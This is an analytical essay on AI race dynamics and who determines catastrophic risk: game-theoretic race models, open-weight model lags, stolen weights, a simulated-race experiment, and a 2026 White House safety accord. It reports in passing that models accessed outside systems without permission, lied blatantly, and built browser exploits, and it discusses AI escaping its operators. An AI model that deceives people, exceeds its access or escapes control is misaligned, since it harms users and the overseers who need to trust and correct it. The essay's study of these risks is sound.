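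Scher put the chance that each of these would meaningfully reduce the risk, if it happened, at 75, 30 and 20 per cent respectively. He doubted that companies would give their rivals valuable secrets. He also argued that somebody would have to act on the evidence, and that if a government used it to stop other companies, that would be a form of centralisation. Davidson disagreed with the last point. He and Hadshar had used "centralisation" to mean a single project training the most capable models, and a country can regulate several projects strictly without merging them.

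Davidson also compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40 per cent chance of solving it. He thought the five would be safer. If solving alignment is enough to make the single project safe, things go well 40 per cent of the time. With five projects, things go well if the two that have solved alignment can contain the other three, so the five are safer only if the chance of containment is above 40 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about that chance, which nobody has measured.

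Each man partly accepted the other's argument. Davidson expected the good apple to win easily at the current level of AI and for a few years after, but thought this could reverse once superhuman AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later exchange in 2025, under *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Scher pointed out that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that he and other customers had used them anyway because they were more capable. He took this as modest evidence against the hope that customers would reward the safest developer. Davidson agreed and had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

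Scher distinguished his argument from the unilateralist's curse, which is also about one actor out of many causing harm. The curse arises when actors disagree about whether something is a good idea and any one of them can do it alone. Suppose releasing a certain model would be a mistake, and each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing their evidence and agreeing to follow the majority. That would not help with the urn, where the danger comes from repeated draws, even if everyone agrees that each draw carries a 5 per cent risk.

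### Can defenders keep up?

Optimists about defence point out that AI will help defenders too. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised a well-known scenario in which the leading AI gains almost godlike powers within a few years. He objected that in this scenario the leader's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He acknowledged that his arguments are stronger if progress takes longer, because other people then have time to build defences.

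Better tools don't guarantee that anybody will build the defence in time. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. Buterin wanted defensive technology to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Fixing software before anyone attacks it is an example of such armour.

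Scher also worries about the number of separate defences the world would need. He expects very capable AI to compress about a century of technological progress into five years, and several of the resulting technologies could be lethal. Aligned systems would have to find a defence against each of them in time. If defenders had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of five such technologies, they would have only a 59 per cent chance of stopping them all. This is a serious difficulty for Davidson's side, although one defence, such as better air filtration, may work against more than one threat.

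The balance probably varies by danger. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine has to be tested, made and given to people. The weakest-link argument is therefore stronger for engineered diseases than for hacking. But recent tests of downloadable models show that attackers have some advantages even in hacking.

### Misuse and the least guarded model

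People who want to misuse AI can choose among models. Suppose an attack requires a model that scores at least 70 on an ability scale. Three closed models score 100, 95 and 90, but their safeguards block the attacker's requests. Two open-weight models score 75 and 40, and the attacker can remove their safeguards. The attacker will use the one that scores 75, because the other isn't capable enough. Better safeguards on any of the other four models would not prevent the attack. The risk depends on the least guarded model that is capable enough for the job, so misuse is closer to the weakest-link rule than the example of the five independent developers was.

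In 2026, the capable models with the weakest safeguards were only a few months behind the best. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks and simulated networks. It found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with an earlier gap of six to ten months. Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to a model that people run on their own computers.

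Other measurements give similar figures, though they don't all show the gap closing. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, put the general lag at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI put it at four months for the first five months of 2026. In October 2026, it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. The top open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

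These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies that run open models for the testers sometimes run them badly.

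AISI describes a lag of several months as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A careful developer's restrictions are therefore useful even when an open-weight rival will catch up, but they only delay the danger, since nobody can recall a published model.

The window is useful only if defenders can act within it. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to locate the flaws and build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

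Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts such models, used an earlier version of GLM to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right, since most hospitals don't have as many skilled engineers as Hugging Face.

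In loss of control, the danger comes from what the system itself does, not from a criminal searching for the weakest safeguards. A model months behind the frontier may be unable to escape its operators, or may face defenders with better AI. If only the most capable system could escape, everyone's risk would depend on its developer's precautions. If several could, their risks would combine as in the example of the five developers.

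The two dangers also call for different precautions. Nielsen (2025) argued in a talk that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it would confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not it escapes control. A model that faithfully does what its user wants poses less risk of loss of control, but it is more dangerous if the user wants to make a weapon.

### Stolen models and uneven precautions

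A careful developer can become the weakest link if somebody steals its model's weights. The thieves can then run the model without its safeguards, just as if the developer had published the weights.

Scher used this as another argument for having fewer projects. In an example with made-up numbers, hackers have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single central project. Three separate projects might each attract less effort, which lowers the chance to 33 per cent apiece. But if the hackers try all three, the chance that at least one project loses its model is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. Each project would have to get its risk down to about 21 per cent for the three together to be as secure as the single one.

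Hadshar agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but she thought the more important question was whether several projects could be secure enough. She expected that the US government could protect two to five of them to a high standard. She also doubted that a single project would employ fewer people than several projects combined, and any employee could leak secrets or spy.

An average across companies can hide the least careful one, which matters most here. In late 2024 Scher judged most companies' published safety policies weak and noted that some developers, including Meta and xAI, had none. Both companies published policies in 2025, but publishing a policy is easier than following it. The gap between closed and open-weight models is harder to close with a policy, because a company that has released a model's weights can no longer cut off people who misuse it.

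Governments can leave the same gap in their rules. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that a new voluntary White House framework provided for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk but apparently did not cover open ones. Such reviews can still make the best models safer and give defenders more time, but they do nothing about the model a hacker is most likely to choose.

### When developers move to avoid the rules

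A country that regulates its own developers may drive some of them to places with less burdensome rules, which Blomquist and colleagues, citing Markus Anderljung and others, call "regulatory flight". Suppose five developers in one country each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 10 per cent. If a new law halved each developer's risk, the total would fall to about 5 per cent. But if one developer responded by moving to a country with lax rules, where its risk rose to 20 per cent, the total would be about 23 per cent, more than twice what it was before the law.

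A frontier developer cannot easily move to another country, because it needs enormous data centres, scarce specialists and paying customers. A government can also apply its rules to every company that sells in the country, wherever the company is based, so a developer that earns much of its income there gains little by leaving. Governments with large markets therefore have more influence than those with small ones. Such rules work less well on developers that give their models away, since they have fewer sales to lose.

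Users can also avoid strict rules without moving, by downloading a model from a country that allows its release. Blomquist and colleagues therefore want many countries to take part in setting and applying standards. They compare these standards to the rules on chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-damaging gases once used in aerosol cans. Those rules needed the participation of countries that used the gases as well as those that made them.

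## When does the leading developer's caution decide the risk for all?

Some AI dangers may come only from the most capable system, in which case other developers' precautions make no direct difference. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of risk as a race. In the model, precautions slow a team down, so a team can become the leader by being careless.

### How much caution a lead can buy

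In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first true AI, which the model assumes will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams never finish building their AIs, so their precautions don't matter.

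A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can let it win and expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. Or the laggard can overtake by taking fewer precautions. Because it starts Δ behind, its safety must be lower than the leader's by more than Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

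(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can get without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e. This matches the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The laggard expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win, and just under 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the laggard would expect 0.24 from staying behind but almost 0.3 from overtaking. It would overtake with a safety of just under 0.3, so the leader's attempt to be more careful than its lead allows would raise the chance of disaster to about 70 per cent.

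The laggard never builds anything in this example, but the leader still limits its caution because the laggard might. If the two teams are exactly level, Δ is zero and so is safety, because each keeps cutting its precautions below the other's until neither takes any.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 2, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster for that range of capabilities.

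| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. More information about capability can also raise it. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability is reluctant to cut corners because it can't tell whether doing so would change the result. It has more reason to cut them if it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

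The ranking of the last two columns can reverse. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 42 per cent chance of disaster when they know everything and 56 per cent when each knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly if each knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

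### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a probability for two states that are racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

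1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive the race is. With a margin of 0.3, the better state wins 57 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the Δ/e of the original model.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that a small advantage is likely to settle them, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that sharing this information made the race safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Keeping capabilities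 secret from rivals is therefore sensible only if the race is likely to be decisive.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by being open about its true capabilities. But they use the case to illustrate their model, and a few chosen cases can't show how often secrecy has this effect.

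They also let the loser affect safety, as it might if both states carried out dangerous tests along the way. Total safety becomes a weighted average:

γ × the winner's safety + (1 − γ) × the loser's safety

Only the winner's precautions count if γ is 1, while both states' count equally, as under summation, if γ is 0.5. The risk of disaster rose as the loser's share grew, whatever the states knew about each other. One reason is that each state takes fewer precautions, since they slow it down as much as before but now provide only part of everyone's safety. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts each state's safety by 45 per cent, for example from 0.8 to 0.44. The other reason is that the loser is often the weaker and less careful state, and its carelessness now adds to the risk. A race can therefore be safer if the outcome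 depends only on the winner.

### When a laggard deploys first

Teams in these models choose their precautions once, but real developers can wait and learn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or keep studying it. A state can deploy the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

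A laggard state deploys a risky version early if it strongly dislikes losing and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise it waits. A disaster can therefore come from the state that is behind, and the leader may take more risk too, to end the race before that happens.

In that case, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a tie is the worst situation. The results differ because a state that has caught up in Stafford and colleagues' model can gain by waiting, since it has a good chance of mastering the technology first and can win safely if it does. But Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor.

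Making a technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster in this model. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if the risk of disaster from each use is above about 20 per cent. If that risk is below about 17 per cent, both states use it. Safety research that cut the risk of each use from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements would eventually reduce the overall risk again.

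### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people take more risks when they fall behind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing Safe or one and a half by choosing Unsafe, which usually also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

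The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But each Unsafe choice increased the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a player who chose Unsafe every time, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

| Greatest possible risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
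| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would influence their choice. The data supported neither prediction. The 10 per cent group did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added it later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups. So something other than the level of risk may explain part of the difference.

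Choosing Unsafe in the 90 per cent group could carry little risk. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in the nine-round race wins the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a player needs to be only slightly less careful than the rival to win.

Players tended to copy their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The planned analysis also allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

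The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and appeared only in an analysis that also accounted for first-round choices, not in simpler ones. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect after their original predictions had failed, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory.

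The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the rival too. The experiment therefore modestly supports the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but it can't show how people would treat a shared danger.

### Does the race in 2026 have a leader?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two American companies, were about level in late 2026. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the two, gives their models the same score of 174. Other developers were not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

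Such gaps may matter even less in practice than on tests. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. Parekh writes that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own unreleased models can do. Each company knows how good its best model is but can only guess at its rival's, much like the teams in the middle column of the first table. Two companies with similar public scores could have unreleased models that are months apart.

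Taken literally, the Δ/e formula implies that two evenly matched companies would take no precautions. But Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models for dangerous abilities and restrict some uses. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading developers seemed to have paused without a formal agreement. He compared this to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. The pause may have been only a gap between releases, but the companies' behaviour suggests that the race is less decisive, or losing it less bad, than the model assumes.

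The premise of a single winner therefore fits 2026 only in part. When a dangerous new ability appears, the few leading companies control the risk at first. By Raschka's figures, someone else can offer an open-weight model with a similar ability within about three to six months, and the leaders then lose that control. The premise would fit much better if AI began to improve itself so quickly that rivals could not close a lead of a few weeks.

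### Who can make the leader more careful?

If the premise does hold, only the leader can lower the risk directly, and its lead gives it time to be cautious. A company that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on extra testing before its rival catches up. The leader in the model always uses its lead for safety, because it has nothing else to gain from winning by a wide margin. A real company may prefer to release its product early and collect the revenue, which leaves less time for testing.

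A company level with its closest rival has no lead to give up for safety, but the two may share a lead over everyone else. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 1 and 0.7, and enmity is 0.6. If the top two compete, the formula gives a safety of zero. If they merge, or make an agreement that each can trust, they are 0.3 ahead of the third team and the formula gives a safety of 0.5. Anthropic and OpenAI could similarly use their shared lead over open-weight models for testing, but only if each trusted the other to do the same.

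In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms makes them spend more on speed and less on safety. In their model, mergers or a cautious public developer can sometimes improve the outcome.

Reducing the loser's losses also helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a pledge by every competitor to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the two teams in the first example each promise to donate half the prize, and consider the donation 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.33, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.9. Even after the donation, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.54.

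Both teams would therefore want the pledge, and they would want it more as the race became more dangerous. But it would be hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that won such a prize might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to hold it to its promise.

Governments of countries without a leading developer can influence this risk only indirectly, by changing the size of the lead or the enmity between the competitors. Making their own companies more careful does not reduce the risk. If a government helps the laggard in the first example halve the gap from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even if the government attaches strict safety conditions to its help.

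Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion when the laggard is hostile and capable enough to gamble. Other countries might then make the world safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But a government would have to know which situation it was in, and a mistake could increase the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest it may be better to build trust between the rivals, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both from deploying. Building trust doesn't require a government to know how far apart the rivals are, because lower enmity never raises the risk in their model or in that of Armstrong and colleagues.

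## Do developers neglect safety because they free-ride or because they race?

A developer may free-ride, neglecting safety because most of the benefit would go to other people. Or it may race, neglecting safety because precautions take time and the first developer to finish wins a prize. In a race, a developer would be tempted to skip precautions even if it bore all the harm itself, which is a reason to doubt that AI safety is mainly a public-goods problem.

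Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of three companies $100 billion. An extra month of testing by one company lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $1 billion to each company. But the delay lowers the testing company's chance of winning a $200 billion market by two points, which costs it $4 billion. It would skip the tests even if it counted the full $3 billion benefit to all three. The tests are still worthwhile for the three together, because the rivals' combined chance of winning rises by as much as the testing company's falls.

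The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both problems. Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, and companies that invest heavily in safety may lose ground to faster rivals. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that racing alone can lead developers to neglect safety, since players often chose Unsafe in a game with no chance to free-ride. But Unsafe moves usually paid more too, so the prize wasn't the players' only reason to choose them.

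### A model with both causes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tried to measure how much free-riding and racing each contribute to the neglect of safety. Gan's model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 per cent. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, and better models speed up research, so the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

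Danger comes both from using a model of a given ability and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers at every later stage. A year of it at the normal rate cuts the later hazard by about 64 per cent. If companies slow down, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at each level. In the main scenario the first effect is larger, so delay makes the world safer.

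A catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three. If they survive, each keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Suppose a company considers delaying by one more month. It would lose 0.25 per cent of the value of its stake by waiting for its money, and another 2.5 per cent because it would be less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 per cent. If all three companies delayed, everyone's chance of survival would rise by some percentage, V. A company that delays alone gains only V/3, because its own work creates only a third of the danger. It therefore accepts the delay only if V is at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 per cent.

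Each company does not count the two-thirds of the danger from its speed that falls on the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Leaving it out is free-riding under the summation rule, because the companies' hazards add up.

A common rule that binds all three changes the calculation. Nobody's odds of winning change when everyone delays together, so the month costs only 0.25 per cent, and each company gets the full benefit V. In general, with N companies, racing stops where

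V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

and the best common rule for the companies stops where V = r. Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

| | Smallest V that justifies a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
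| They race, but each counts the harm to all three | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Some research continues even at a research share of 0.06 per cent, because the companies' computing power is assumed to grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. But companies that had almost stopped improving their models might struggle to pay for so many chips.

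### Why the order matters

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first achieves 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the reduction, which leaves 9 per cent for the hazard externality. Removing the externality first achieves 61 per cent of the reduction and leaves 39 per cent for the contest. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the reduction and the externality for about 35 per cent.

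The answer depends on which cause is removed first, because the two multiply each other. The contest raises the loss from a month's delay from 0.25 to 2.75 per cent, and the externality triples that loss, whatever its size. Removing either cause also removes most of the other's effect, so whichever is removed first gets credit for the effect they produce together.

The model also leaves out most of the harm that concerns people who call AI safety a global public good. When Gan removes the externality, each company counts its two rivals' losses but not the public's. By the model's formula, a company that counted harm 33 times as large as its own loss would accept a month's delay whenever V was at least 0.25 per cent, and so would go as slowly as under the common rule, even with the contest unchanged. A catastrophe that killed most people would surely be more than 33 times as bad as one company's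 ruin. So the claim that developers would race even if they bore all the harm holds in the model only if "all the harm" means the harm to the three companies.

### Where the numbers come from

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Gan assumed the size of the prize and the 50 per cent research share, then chose the strength of the contest that would make companies race at that share, so a large role for the contest is partly built in. The exercise does show that discounting and the externality can't explain such a fast race by themselves if the danger is as great as it is in the scenario.

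If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when it is removed before free-riding is, and 20 per cent when it is removed after. The average is 44 per cent, so free-riding becomes the larger cause. When the danger is smaller, a company has less reason to slow down for its own sake, and a smaller prize is enough to make it race.

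The calibration fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the externality alone would then push companies past the assumed research share. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent. Gan's figure should be higher because it assumes a rapid takeoff, but someone who accepts the survey figures even for a rapid takeoff does not need a prize to explain the race.

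The calibration also fails when the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The danger is then concentrated in so few months that hurrying through them greatly reduces exposure, and no strength of contest makes 50 per cent a stable choice. This is a serious limit because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. When Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest at its original value, companies in a 9- or 12-month takeoff race even harder, putting 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research.

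The calibration also depends on how useful delay is. The main scenario assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The calibration fails if the pause would leave that chance above about 49 per cent, or if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from using models rather than from training stronger ones. If companies learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and they would hurry even under the common rule.

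### More companies, or one that holds back

In the model, adding companies makes each one race harder, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and gives weight to a smaller share of the danger. When there are two companies, they put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research. With three, they put in 50 per cent, and with four, 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

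This comparison holds the industry's total danger fixed at any given speed. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may race less hard once there are more than three of them. The total risk still rises with every company added, at least up to the five that Gan tested.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Gan, although their model fixes the industry's total resources and Gan's gives each new company its own computing power. The result therefore doesn't depend on how companies get their resources, but both models assume a large reward for coming first.

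Their model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), but above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

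For example, suppose AGI carries a 60 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200, and otherwise the winner gains 100. Winning is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200, or −80, while losing is worth −120. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner. The expected loss of 120 is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Tan's *The Suicide Region* finds the same cancellation in a model of the United States and China. In Gan's model the danger doesn't cancel out completely, because a company that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely.

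The two sets of results differ more on whether one cautious company can change the race. According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's calculation, if one of the three companies cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, and that reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the cautious company's own cut, which would lower the risk to about 61 per cent even if its rivals didn't respond.

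Rivals may even speed up when one company slows down slightly. The slowdown makes them more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But speeding up also improves their odds by more than before. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each company keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that business.

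### Publishing every finding

In the model, companies would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published all their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would weigh the danger and the benefits of speed in the same proportion as the whole industry does. In practice they might do even less research, because the model leaves out the cost of work that helps rivals as much as the company that pays for it.

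Full publication is more useful for explaining the race than as a policy. Real publication would fall well short of this ideal. A company that released its findings three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to hurry. Foreign developers could also use the findings, which Gan leaves out of the model. The model covers only catastrophes in which AI escapes control or fails, so its results don't count the harm criminals could cause with the published findings.

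### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

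1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, especially where hacking or biological and chemical threats are concerned. They must also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this work.

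The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to require the four layers by law.

Recent accidents influenced the accord's wording. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the line about breaking into other systems to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing.

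Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). It also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a company can't easily tell whether its rivals are keeping their promises.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because each company can still choose its speed, so the reward for speed stays the same. Audits could still make the companies safer. If audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But the companies would respond by putting the rest of their computing power into capability research and none into serving customers. If they kept the same safety share and also followed a common rule on speed,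 the chance would be about 4 per cent.

Something similar happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 per cent improvement would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if companies kept the same speed. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66 per cent.

Defenders of the accord could answer that audits can slow companies down indirectly. The text requires companies to fix the problems that auditors find, which may take months for a serious one. If every company had to finish these repairs before training a stronger model, the audits would work somewhat like a speed limit. Gan's model leaves this effect out, and Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't assess how well the audits would work. But the quoted text sets no deadline for repairs and doesn't require companies to pause training during them.

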